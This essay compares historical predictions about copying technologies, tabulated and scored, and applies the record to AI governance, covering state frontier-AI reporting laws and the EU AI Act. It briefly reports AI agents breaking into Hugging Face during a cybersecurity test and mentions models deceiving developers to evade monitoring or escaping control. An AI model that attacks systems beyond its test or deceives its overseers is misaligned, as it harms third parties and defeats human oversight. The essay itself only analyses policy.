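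Stock images come closer to Chhabria's case, since photographers sell finished pictures that may also have trained the models competing with them. Samuel Goldberg and H. Tai Lam studied a marketplace that began accepting AI images in December 2022. The number of pictures offered each month rose by nearly 80 per cent, and the number of artists working without AI fell by nearly a quarter. Buyers gained from the wider choice. This is the clearest measured example of dilution, but it comes from one site, and some of the artists no longer there may have moved to others.

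AI-generated music is being uploaded in large numbers, but so far people listen to little of it. The French streaming service Deezer said it was receiving about 10,000 wholly AI-generated tracks a day in January 2025 and 50,000 a day in November, when they made up a third of all its uploads. They accounted for about 0.5 per cent of plays, and Deezer judged up to 70 per cent of those plays fraudulent and excluded them from the royalty pool. On those figures, as little as 0.15 per cent of genuine listening went to AI tracks. Deezer sells software that detects such music, so it has a reason to emphasise the uploads but little reason to understate the plays.

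Websites have the most immediate complaint. The Pew Research Center tracked the browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025. They clicked on an ordinary search result in 8 per cent of visits to a Google page with an AI summary, compared with 15 per cent without one, and clicked on a link inside the summary in 1 per cent. Google shows summaries mostly for questions that a short answer can settle, so the difference partly reflects the kind of question asked. Maria del Rio-Chanona, Nadzeya Laurentsyeva and Johannes Wachs made a firmer comparison. They found that activity on Stack Overflow, where programmers answer one another's questions, fell by about 25 per cent in the six months after ChatGPT's launch relative to similar Russian and Chinese sites, whose users had less access to ChatGPT. Neither study separates the effect of what a model learned in training from the effect of what it fetches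 from the web on request, and a court could forbid the fetching while allowing the training.

### What would refute each forecast

CISAC, the international federation of societies like GEMA, said in December 2024 that AI would put 24 per cent of music creators' revenue at risk by 2028. "At risk" is vague enough that CISAC could defend the forecast if losses were smaller, but if creators' income in 2028 is close to its earlier trend, the warning will have been wrong.

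| Forecast | Result that would refute it | Evidence by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Chhabria and the Copyright Office: AI works will cut the sales of the human works they learned from | Several years of abundant AI books with no relative fall in the income of new romance and thriller writers | A flood of new books, no visible fall in print sales, fewer human artists on one image site |
| Alsup: training copies will not displace demand for authors' books | Sales of books that a model has memorised falling faster than sales of similar books it has not | Nobody has published this comparison |
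| Sag: licensing cannot cover the text that leading models need | A collective licence that covers most of the open web and that small developers can afford | Large deals with large owners only |
| Justice Department: a duty to buy licences would hold back American AI | American developers losing on fair use and keeping their lead while they pay | No American court has imposed the duty on a developer of general-purpose models |

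The first test is the most practical, because genres differ in how easily AI can imitate them and publishers already record sales by genre. It would still need the comparison with a model trained only on licensed text. A developer could train two models that are identical except that only one was trained on the disputed books, then ask readers to choose between their outputs. Judge Stein has months of evidence from both sides, but nobody has reported such an experiment in the public filings.

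## How the forecasts compare

Nobody can score the AI forecasts yet, but enough time has passed to score most of the older ones. The table lists 29 predictions from the six historical cases, in the order of the cases. "Interested parties" are people or companies with money at stake, and the lawyers and lobbyists who spoke for them. The third column shows what each prediction was about: the income of creators or copyright owners, the supply of new works, public access, or invention, which includes the fate of new products and services.

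| Who and when | Group | Effect on | Prediction | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stationers' Company, 1643 | Interested party | Supply | Without exclusive rights, great books will go unwritten | Cannot be tested |
| London booksellers, 1707 | Interested party | Supply | Piracy will stop learned men writing | Half right |
| Lord Camden, 1774 | Judge | Access | Perpetual copyright will keep books expensive | Half right |
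| London booksellers, 1774 | Interested party | Income | Losing perpetual copyright will ruin the trade | Wrong |
| Sousa, 1906 | Interested party | Supply | Unpaid composers will stop writing | Cannot be tested |
| Music publishers, 1900s | Interested party | Income | Machines will displace printed music | Half right |
| O'Connell, for piano makers, 1906 | Interested party | Invention | One company will control music rolls | Cannot be tested |
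| Breyer, 1970 | Scholar | Income | Book publishers would suffer less without copyright than they fear | Cannot be tested |
| Nimmer, 1972 | Scholar | Income | If readers may photocopy whole books, nobody will need to buy them | Wrong |
| Trial judge in *Williams & Wilkins*, 1972 | Judge | Income | Cancellations and rising prices will feed each other and endanger journals | Half right |
| Court of Claims majority, 1973 | Judge | Income | Library photocopying will not seriously harm journals | Half right |
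| Court of Claims majority, 1973 | Judge | Access | Medical research will suffer if the copying stops | Cannot be tested |
| President of Williams & Wilkins, 1970s | Interested party | Supply | Photocopying will close many journals | Wrong |
| Judge Ferguson, 1979 | Judge | Income | Home taping will not harm the film studios | Half right |
| Record industry, 1981 | Interested party | Income | Home taping is killing music | Wrong |
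| Valenti, 1982 | Interested party | Income | The video recorder will wreck the later markets for films | Wrong |
| Record companies, 2000 | Interested party | Income | Napster's users will buy fewer records | Borne out |
| Judge Patel, 2000 | Judge | Invention | Napster will keep its users if it has to stop infringing | Wrong |
| Ulrich, 2000 | Interested party | Supply | Free downloading will silence diverse musicians | Wrong |
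| Lunney, 2001 | Scholar | Supply | Lost revenue will barely reduce the supply of music | Half right |
| Ku, 2002 | Scholar | Income | Musicians will earn a living in other ways | Half right |
| Breyer, 2005 | Judge | Invention | Lawful uses of file-sharing software will grow | Half right |
| Goldstein, 1994 | Scholar | Access | A network will offer any music or film for a fee per play | Half right |
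| Samuelson, 1996 | Scholar | Access | Owners will open the network only to people who pay per use | Half right |
| Netanel and Fisher, 2002–04 | Scholar | Income | Ordinary licensing cannot sustain music while copying is free | Wrong |
| Lessig, 2004 | Scholar | Access | Within ten years, subscribing will be easier than file sharing | Borne out |
| Television networks, 2006–09 | Interested party | Income | Remote recorders will undercut paid video on demand | Wrong |
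| Aereo and its supporters, 2014 | Interested party | Invention | A ruling against Aereo will endanger cloud storage | Wrong |
| Breyer, 2014 | Judge | Invention | A limited ruling against Aereo will not discourage other technologies | Borne out |

The totals are as follows.

| | Borne out | Half right | Wrong | Cannot be tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interested parties | 1 | 2 | 7 | 3 |
| Judges | 1 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
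| Scholars | 1 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Income | 1 | 5 | 6 | 1 |
| Supply | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Access | 1 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Invention | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

These counts are rough, since a different choice of 29 predictions would give different totals, but interested parties clearly did worst. Only three of their ten testable predictions got even the direction right, compared with six of seven for judges and five of seven for scholars. They usually erred by predicting ruin when the effect turned out to be small or favourable. Technology companies made this mistake too, as Aereo did in its warning about cloud storage.

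Judges did better partly because they claimed less. Many more outcomes are consistent with a forecast of "no serious harm" than with one of "ruin." Judges also sometimes made no prediction, as in 1908, when the Supreme Court ruled on piano rolls without predicting anything about composers.

None of the warnings in the table that new works would dry up proved right, although Waldfogel and Telang found that copying did reduce film production in India. The five predictions about access were the most accurate, and scholars made three of them. Goldstein, Samuelson and Lessig were describing what a network could do. Engineers already partly knew this, and it is probably easier to predict than how millions of people will spend their money.

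### Patterns and their exceptions

Forecasters tended to predict the direction of change better than how it would happen. Of the 24 testable predictions, 14 had the right direction, but 11 of those missed the cause, size or timing. The trial judge in the photocopying case expected journals to lose readers and raise their prices, but did not foresee that libraries would keep paying. The main exception is file sharing, where the record companies foresaw both the lost sales and how they would happen.

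Both sides often missed new markets. Breyer (2005), in *Metro-Goldwyn-Mayer Studios Inc. v. Grokster, Ltd*, pointed out that the *Sony* opinions never mentioned home-video rental. Picker's *From Edison to the Broadcast Flag* explains that makers of video recorders did not need the studios' consent in advance to get their machines into homes, while the rival videodisc depended on prerecorded films. A family could use a recorder as soon as it bought one, even before there was a rental shop nearby.

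Goldstein, Volokh and Lessig all predicted paid digital music. But the experience with file sharing suggests that a new market may not make up for the old one. Even with streaming, American recorded music revenue in 2024 was well below its 1999 level, adjusted for inflation.

Sales figures at the time of a lawsuit were a poor predictor of later harm. Journal subscriptions were growing before *Williams & Wilkins*, and record sales were growing before the Napster ruling, but personal subscriptions and record sales then fell for years. In the Betamax case, however, the studios had no losses to show at the time and suffered none later.

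Surveys of users predicted effects better than sales totals did. Deborah Jay's survey of students who used Napster was evidence of present harm, and it correctly indicated the direction of the effect. The two surveys of Betamax owners, which found mostly time-shifting, were also good predictors.

Fees and rules often lasted longer than the technology they were written for. The two-cent royalty outlasted the player piano by decades, and the 1992 levy on digital audio recorders is still law although Sony has stopped making them. The reverse happened with file sharing. People were still using BitTorrent when *Cox* ended liability based on knowledge alone, one ground on which Napster lost its appeal.

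### Breyer in 1970, 2005 and 2014

Stephen Breyer made predictions about copying technology over 44 years, first as a professor and then as a judge. In *The Uneasy Case for Copyright* (1970), he concluded that extending copyright would be unnecessary and harmful. Samuelson (2011) checked his claims about computer programs in *The Uneasy Case for Software Copyrights Revisited*.

Breyer had first asked how software companies recovered their costs. Program sales reached about $450 million in 1969, but in five years developers had registered only about 200 programs with the Copyright Office. Computer makers sold operating software and hardware together at a single price, and the software usually ran only on that hardware. Developers tailored most other programs to a particular customer, who paid for the work. Someone who copied either kind of program would have had little to sell.

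Samuelson thinks Breyer's doubts about software copyright were justified in 1970. He listed developments that would strengthen the case for copyright, and she notes that they later happened. He did not foresee that an independent company might sell one operating system for many makers' computers, as Microsoft did with Windows. He did expect more time-sharing, in which hundreds or thousands of people would use programs on a central computer over communication lines. Personal computers displaced time-sharing for a while, but cloud computing resembles it. Samuelson asks who will need copyright if all the important programs move to the cloud.

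In his 2005 *Grokster* opinion, Breyer wrote that judges have "no specialized technical ability" to say what will be feasible or commercially viable. He gave the example of software that would filter out infringing files. The film studios said it was easy to add, while Grokster and several apparently disinterested computer scientists said it was not. Breyer favored the *Sony* rule partly because it spared judges from deciding such disputes.

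A few pages earlier, he had made a technological forecast of his own. He expected people to use file-sharing networks for old films, digital photographs, podcasts and BBC programmes, because organisations had begun to offer them through those networks. People did share all of these lawfully, but mostly through ordinary websites.

Breyer's 2014 forecast about the Aereo ruling has held up, but he had some control over that result, since he wrote the opinion and could keep it narrow.

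Three forecasts are too few to measure anyone's accuracy. Breyer's 1970 article is the most useful of them because he listed the evidence that would weaken his argument, so Samuelson could check the list four decades later.

### Lemley, Hart and the falling sky

Many critics say that the copyright industries always raise false alarms. The best-known version of this argument is Lemley's *Is the Sky Falling on the Content Industries?* (2011). He argues that the industries predicted disaster from a series of technologies, including photography, the gramophone, radio, cable television, the photocopier, the video recorder, Napster and digital television recorders, and survived each time. He says they have a "Chicken Little problem" and does not blame anyone who doubts their next warning.

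Lemley concedes that each technology reduced some kinds of income while creating others, and that many of them eventually came under copyright, often through a compulsory or collective licence.

File sharing is his weakest example. He wrote that there were more legal music sales in 2008 than ever before, and that 70 per cent of them were downloads. But he was counting a 99-cent song as one sale, the same as a $15 album. Americans' total spending on recorded music fell by about 40 per cent between 1999 and 2008.

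Terry Hart, a lawyer who wrote the blog Copyhype and later worked for the Copyright Alliance, replied to a draft of Lemley's essay the month it appeared. He called the idea that the industries expected nobody to create new work a straw man, and asked readers for a serious example. Lemley's essay includes something close to one, Sousa's warning that if composers got no just reward, "compositions will no longer flow from their pens".

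Hart's better objection was that Lemley had lumped together very different businesses and inventions. Hart separated machines that reproduced works in a new way, machines that changed how people experienced them, such as the video recorder, and machines that merely made copying easier, such as cassettes and MP3 files. These distinctions help explain why the video recorder and Napster had such different effects. They don't explain why record sales doubled in the cassette era and collapsed in the MP3 era, since Hart put both formats in the same category.

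He also cited Liebowitz's estimate that record sales took nearly 25 years to recover from the arrival of radio. Even if an industry survives a new technology, many of its workers can lose their living during such a long recovery.

Both writers chose their cases. In Copyhype (2011), Hart collected more than two dozen articles, speeches and court briefs that all relied on the same two men, Sousa and Valenti. The criticism that such examples are selective is fair, and it also applies to the table above, because later writers tend to preserve the warnings that look silliest.

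Hart's next Copyhype post quoted executives who had welcomed new technology. Otto Heinemann, whose company ran Okeh Records, was sure that radio helped to sell records. Record sales then collapsed, though the Depression caused part of the fall. Hart also quoted studio heads who saw nothing to fear from television in 1928, and acknowledged that it later took audiences away from cinemas. His examples show that copyright owners did not always oppose new technology, but also that the optimists could be wrong.

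His most useful example is a forecast by users of copyrighted work rather than its owners. In 1924 broadcasters and their allies told the Senate that having to pay composers would end radio. Courts made them pay, but radio ownership still rose from about one household in five in 1926 to two in three less than ten years later.

Neither Lemley nor Hart properly considers what would have happened otherwise. Lemley treats an industry's survival as evidence that the warning was false, but the industry might have earned much more without the new technology. Hart credits changes in the law for growth that might have happened anyway.

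Hart is right that some warnings, such as Sousa's, led to new laws, which makes them hard to test. Lemley's argument is strongest for video recorders and cassettes in the United States, because Congress imposed no levy on either and the predicted ruin did not come. The record companies won in court against Napster, but their revenue collapsed anyway. Past false alarms are a good reason to distrust predictions of ruin, but they don't show that a new technology will do little damage.

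### How well experts forecast

Most research on legal forecasting is about predicting who will win a case, which is easier than predicting what the ruling will do. A lawyer predicting a ruling chooses between a few outcomes and usually learns the result within months or years. Predicting the effects means guessing how companies, users and legislators will respond, perhaps for decades, and often nobody checks the prediction. Lance Rose, for example, correctly predicted in 1995 that the authorities would act against online pirates but was wrong that copyright owners' profits would be safe.

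Experts struggle even with the easier question of how a court will rule. *Competing Approaches to Predicting Supreme Court Decision Making* (Martin, Quinn and colleagues, 2004) compared 83 legal experts with a statistical model in predicting cases from the Court's 2002 term. The experts were law professors and appellate lawyers, and 38 of them had clerked for a justice. The model used six simple facts about each case, such as which court it came from, who was appealing and whether the lower court's ruling was liberal or conservative. Its predictions were based on patterns in the 628 cases that the same nine justices had already decided.

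The model predicted 75 per cent of the outcomes correctly, and the experts predicted 59 per cent. The experts were slightly better at predicting individual votes, but they were worst at predicting those of Justice O'Connor, whose vote often decided the result. They did better than the model on technical questions about the courts' own powers, where the details of a statute mattered. The comparison covered only 68 cases from one term, and the researchers warned that another term or another group of experts might give a different result.

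Newer models are more accurate. Stiglitz (2026), in *The Predictable Court*, trained an AI model on fifteen years of Supreme Court decisions, filings and oral arguments. The model predicted 82 per cent of cases correctly in the term that ended in 2025, compared with 76 per cent for the leading public forecasting contest. The contest's forecasts were more accurate on individual votes.

*Predicting the Court* (Stillwell and Harrington, 2026) tested four general-purpose models from 2025, since replaced by stronger ones, on the following term, which included *Cox*. The study found that the usual scores overstated the models' ability, because much of their accuracy on votes came from the justices' ordinary ideological alignment. The models also predicted too many ideological splits in politically charged cases that the Court decided on narrow grounds.

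The Supreme Court hears unusual cases, so ordinary lawsuits are a useful check. In *Limits of Predictability in Civil Litigation*, Lera, Firouzi and colleagues (2026) used 102,721 civil cases to build and test a model that predicted whether the plaintiff would win, lose or settle, using only documents filed before the case ended. The model was right 61 per cent of the time, while always predicting that the plaintiff would lose would have been right roughly 44 per cent of the time. When the model gave a win or a loss more than a 90 per cent chance, it was right at least 95 per cent of the time. Intellectual property disputes were among the hardest to predict.

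Lawyers also tend to overestimate their own chances. Goodman-Delahunty, Granhag and colleagues (2010), in *Insightful or Wishful*, asked 481 American lawyers with a case heading for trial to name the least they would count as a win and to estimate their chance of getting it. On average they estimated 64 per cent, and 57 per cent of them succeeded. The gap was modest overall, but the most confident lawyers were the most overconfident. Those with more than ten years' experience did no better than the rest, and thinking of reasons they might fail didn't reduce their overconfidence. After the cases ended, 66 per cent said they had met their goal, so some had apparently misremembered it, which would make it harder to learn from their mistakes.

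Judges may be similarly overconfident. *Optimistic Overconfidence*, an article in the *University of Illinois Law Review*, reports that nearly 90 per cent of magistrate judges believe that higher courts reverse their decisions less often than those of most of their peers.

The closest research on predicting effects comes from outside law. For *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), the psychologist Philip Tetlock spent about twenty years collecting more than 80,000 predictions from 284 people who advised or commented on politics and economics. He asked them for the probabilities of specific outcomes, such as something rising, falling or staying about the same. On average, their predictions were no more accurate than rating every outcome equally likely, and less accurate than simple rules such as assuming that recent trends would continue. Specialists did hardly better than well-informed outsiders.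 People who drew on many ideas and doubted their own conclusions did better than those who applied one big theory to everything.

Extending existing trends would have produced a better forecast than Valenti's in 1982, because film revenue kept growing, but a very poor one for recorded music in 1999. Nobody appears to have run a test like Tetlock's on legal scholars' predictions about the effects of rulings. The 29 predictions in the table are a poor substitute, since few included a date and none included a numerical probability.

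## What the record means for governing AI

Copyright is a small part of what lawmakers want experts to predict about AI. Lawmakers also ask about jobs, the concentration of power, deliberate misuse and accidents, and some of these resemble the copying cases much more than others.

Of the harms people fear from AI, job losses most resemble those of copying technologies. They build up over months or years, economists can measure them, as they have on freelancing sites, and a government can replace some of the lost income. The fear that AI will concentrate power resembles the 1906 warning that one company would control music rolls, except that people now worry about political power as well as prices. Rules can also concentrate power if only the largest companies can afford to comply.

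Telephone surveys of ordinary Betamax owners predicted the effects of home taping well, but misuse of AI depends on a few dangerous people, and a survey of ordinary chatbot users would reveal nothing about the one who wants help making a pathogen. Copying also has no real counterpart to AI accidents, in which a system does something its developer did not intend, because a video recorder did not act on its own. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity test. METR, an independent evaluator, found that about 700 agents had joined the attack.

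### Collingridge's dilemma

All four harms raise a problem of timing that Collingridge, in *The social control of technology* (1980), called the dilemma of control. While a technology is new, people could change it cheaply, but nobody knows enough about its harms to justify doing so. By the time the harms are plain, businesses and households have come to rely on the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, in the *UCLA Law Review*, explains that the effects become evident only as people deploy the technology, scale it up and build it into the economy. Those same steps make the technology harder to control.

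Collingridge thought it impossible to predict a technology's social effects early on. Instead of calling for better forecasters, he preferred technologies and policies that people could easily reverse if they turned out badly.

The copying cases confirm that people know little about a new technology's effects early on, but they don't show that controlling it later is hopeless. Although closing Napster only sent its users elsewhere, Congress limited library photocopying seventeen years after the Xerox 914 came out and ended the jukebox operators' exemption after nearly seventy. AI poses a problem like Napster's because once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can download them, and no later law will recover every copy.

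### Carrying the record over

The case for applying the record on copying technologies to AI is that the same courts and legislatures will make the decisions, and they will again rely heavily on witnesses with a stake in the outcome. The harm is again uncertain, so somebody must decide who bears the risk of a mistake, the question Stevens and Blackmun disagreed on in the Betamax case.

Some people make claims about both copyright and the dangers of AI. Matthew Butterick is a lawyer for the plaintiffs in eight copyright lawsuits against AI companies. In 2024 he predicted that a catastrophe was much more likely to result from a failure of alignment, meaning AI that does not do what people intend, than from a malignant machine. In *Big AI to humanity* (2026), he wrote that this prediction was "ripening". The Hugging Face break-in gives it some support, but he also opposes the companies in court.

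The main objection to applying this record to AI is that money can't repair some of the harms AI could cause. Fisher could calculate a tax to cover a year's losses from free copying, but nobody could calculate one to make up for an epidemic. AI also changes faster than courts can decide cases about it. The appeals court ruled on ROSS's search engine more than five years after the company had closed.

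The record covers only six cases, mostly American, and the same companies and arguments recur across them. Seven of the ten testable predictions by interested parties were wrong. Those ten are not a random sample, and even if they were, the true failure rate could be anywhere from about 35 to 93 per cent.

The record on copying technologies is more useful for judging expert testimony about AI than for estimating how dangerous AI is. Lawmakers can reasonably ask experts who is paying them, insist that predictions include a date and a number, and expect the effects to come about in a different way than the experts describe.

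### False alarms and the chance of disaster

The video recorder did not bring the ruin that people predicted, but it doesn't follow that warnings about AI are probably wrong too. A small calculation shows why. Suppose a technology has a 2 per cent chance of causing a disaster, and trade associations always warn of ruin when it is coming and 90 per cent of the time when it isn't.

1. Out of 1,000 such technologies, 20 cause a disaster, and all 20 come with a warning.
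2. Of the 980 harmless ones, 882 come with a warning too.
3. So 20 of the 902 technologies with a warning cause a disaster, or about 2.2 per cent.

The warning is nearly worthless as evidence, but it does not lower the chance of disaster, which stays at about 2 per cent. Anyone who ignores the warning still has to estimate the danger some other way, for instance by testing what AI systems can do.

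People who warned about copying usually expected to lose money from it, but many warnings about AI come from academics with no product to protect, and others come from people at the companies that build it. A company might gain from exaggerating its product's power or from rules that small rivals can't afford to follow. Its warnings should be discounted too, but the copying record can't show by how much.

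A small chance also matters more when the harm is large. A precaution is worth its cost if it costs less than the chance of harm, times the size of the harm, times the share of the harm it would prevent. If there is a 2 per cent chance of a $50 billion loss, a rule that would prevent half of it is worth up to $500 million. This arithmetic is easy to abuse, because an imaginary harm of unlimited size would justify any rule. Both the chance of harm and the effectiveness of the rule need evidence.

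### Legal designs and the foresight they need

Laws differ in how much they rely on forecasts. The table runs from courts and legislatures that wait to those that act before anybody is hurt.

| Design | What somebody has to foresee | Cost of a wrong forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting for proof of harm | That the harm will be gradual and repairable | Victims suffer before the law acts |
| Temporary ruling until legislators act | That they will act soon | The stopgap becomes permanent |
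| Compulsory licence with an adjustable rate | Who will lose income, and roughly how much | Somebody gets too much or too little until the next adjustment |
| Reporting and audit duties | Which facts will matter | Officials collect the wrong ones |
| Sunset and review clauses | When better evidence will exist | The law lapses or continues at a bad time |
| Precautionary limits | Which systems are dangerous | The public loses useful products, perhaps without knowing it |

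Waiting to restrict a technology makes sense for harms like lost sales, and it also produces evidence of the technology's effects. The 1973 photocopying ruling worked as a "holding operation" because Congress was already revising the copyright statute. A court that issued a similar ruling on AI today would be relying on Congress to act when no such bill is close to passing.

A compulsory licence could suit AI's effects on writers and musicians, because the harm to them is lost income. The two-cent fee of 1909 shows why the rate must be adjustable. A licence makes little sense for misuse or accidents, because the aim is to prevent them, not to charge for them.

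A review clause requires officials to reexamine a law, but nothing changes if legislators ignore their advice. The U.S. Copyright Office was collecting lawyers' views on the two-cent fee in 1957, and Congress did not raise it until 1976. A sunset clause is stronger because the rule ends unless somebody renews it. In American copyright law, for example, the Librarian of Congress can exempt certain uses from the ban on breaking digital locks, but each exemption expires after three years, so its supporters must keep making their case.

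Precautionary limits need the most foresight, though less if they are conditional. In a 2024 article in *Science*, "Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress", the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and two dozen co-authors proposed rules that would take effect automatically when AI reached specified capabilities and relax if progress slowed. Legislators would not have to predict when AI would reach those capabilities, but they would still have to know which ones are dangerous and have tests that reliably detect them.

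### Three state laws

American states have mostly chosen to require reporting from AI developers. In 2024, California governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, which would have barred developers from releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. In 2025 he signed SB 53, which an official analysis for the California Assembly says takes "a very light-touch approach". New York first enacted a law with a similar ban, according to the text reprinted by Counsel Stack, but Governor Kathy Hochul signed a replacement without the ban in March 2026.

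California, New York and Illinois now have similar laws. The main duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. They must publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce "catastrophic risk". AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an unofficial copy of the statute, defines this as a risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve expert-level help with weapons such as biological ones, a crime such as a cyberattack that a model commits without supervision, or a model that escapes its developer's or user's control. The definition does not cover job losses or the concentration of power.

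| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | Since January 2026 | From 1 January 2027 | From 1 January 2027 |
| Deadline for reporting a critical incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Independent audit | Not required | Not required | Yearly from 2028 |
| First official advice on updating the law | By 1 January 2027 | 2028 | 2029 |

New York is still preparing. Its financial regulator opened registration for developers on 10 November 2026, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026), and the attorney general announced an AI enforcement unit a week later. Illinois will not require the published frameworks until 2028. Auditors there must have no financial interest in the developer, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, a guide by the law firm Morrison Foerster.

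These laws require written claims that somebody can check later, which the copying forecasters rarely provided. A developer must state which capabilities it would treat as dangerous and what it would do about them, and in all three states it can be fined for breaking its own framework. But the developer sets those thresholds itself. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) points out that the Illinois audits confirm compliance with the companies' own standards, so a company with weak standards could pass.

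The reporting duties have a more serious gap. The three laws define four kinds of critical safety incident, three of which apply only after somebody has been hurt or a catastrophic risk has caused harm. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get round monitoring, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. Nobody was hurt in the Hugging Face break-in, and lawyers could argue about whether it fits the fourth kind. An earlier New York bill also covered the theft of model weights and serious failures of a developer's controls, when these gave demonstrable evidence of increased risk. Aviation regulators learn a great deal from near misses, but the three laws' narrower definition will probably give the states few to study.

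The thresholds are also forecasts, because the figure of 10^26 operations rests on the assumption that danger depends on how much computing went into training. The 1909 Act similarly rested on the assumption that the price of a record would stay roughly the same. California's legislators acknowledged in the statute that smaller companies' models might one day pose a catastrophic risk. They told a state department to recommend changes to the definitions every year, but only the legislature can adopt them. New York's regulator can write detailed rules, but the statute sets the threshold.

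AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report from a think tank that generally favours free markets, calls mandatory transparency the right starting point because AI changes faster than prescriptive rules can. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, has said the state could go further and require safeguards such as a "kill switch" (Spangler, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*, 2026). This is close to what Collingridge wanted, because a way to shut a system down is useful even if nobody foresaw what would go wrong. A kill switch would not work on a model that people had downloaded to their own computers.

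The federal government may override the states' rules. President Trump signed an order in December 2025 that threatened lawsuits over the "most onerous and excessive" state AI laws, according to the law firm Davis Polk. All three states let companies meet certain duties by complying with equivalent federal rules, but no federal standard for reporting incidents existed when the firm reviewed New York's final text.

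### The European timetable

The European Union tried to regulate earlier and in more detail. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, nineteen months before ChatGPT appeared. The draft sorted AI systems mainly by intended use, such as screening job applicants, and a chatbot with many uses did not fit this scheme. Legislators added separate rules for general-purpose models before passing the Act in 2024.

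The EU AI Act's bans on a few practices, including social scoring, took effect in February 2025, and duties for developers of general-purpose models followed that August. The duties for high-risk uses, such as hiring, were due in August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay, partly because the technical standards that companies needed were not ready. The EU has since delayed the high-risk duties to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into products such as toys and lifts.

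The EU AI Act's drafters failed to foresee both the technology and how long their own preparations would take. But they could correct the Act without starting again. The Act also lets the Commission change the list of high-risk uses and the computing threshold for the strictest model rules without a new law. That threshold is 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American figure.

### Resilience or early precaution

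Researchers who take AI seriously disagree about how much to do before the harm is clear. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call advanced AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly. They think human and organisational change will limit the pace of its effects more than technical progress will. They want many defences against AI risks, with alignment as only one of them, and say that resilience, the most neglected, "must become central". Resilience here means society's ability to withstand and recover from attacks and accidents, for instance by repairing vulnerable software quickly.

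They expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so they don't want to rely on restricting access. They accept that slowing change can buy valuable time, but they object to making the preservation of existing institutions a goal in itself, and cite resistance to self-driving cars that are safer than human drivers. They think many AI executives and some of the industry's harshest critics mistakenly treat the technology as all-powerful and overlook the obstacles to its effects.

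Bengio puts more weight on acting early. He chairs the International AI Safety Report, a review of the evidence by about a hundred experts, backed by some thirty governments. Its first full edition, in January 2025, described an "evidence dilemma" much like Collingridge's. Acting on thin evidence may produce useless or unnecessary rules, but waiting for stronger evidence may leave society unprepared or make some harms impossible to prevent. The report does not recommend particular policies, but in the *Science* article Bengio and his co-authors argued that governments should be ready to license the most capable systems and to halt their development if worrying abilities appeared. In October 2025 he signed a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it.

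The positions overlap. Bengio's co-authors also wanted society to adapt, and Kapoor and colleagues plan to measure AI's progress in automating AI research for early warning of its effects. Both groups would probably benefit from better incident reports.

The copying record gives each side some support. Record companies adapted slowly to file sharing, as Kapoor and colleagues would expect of any organisation. But a technology can spread and do damage long before the institutions around it adjust, as Napster did. That delay was survivable when the harm was lost record sales. Whether a similar delay would be survivable with AI depends largely on whether smaller, recoverable accidents come before a severe one, giving reporting and resilience time to work. Otherwise, only limits set in advance would help.
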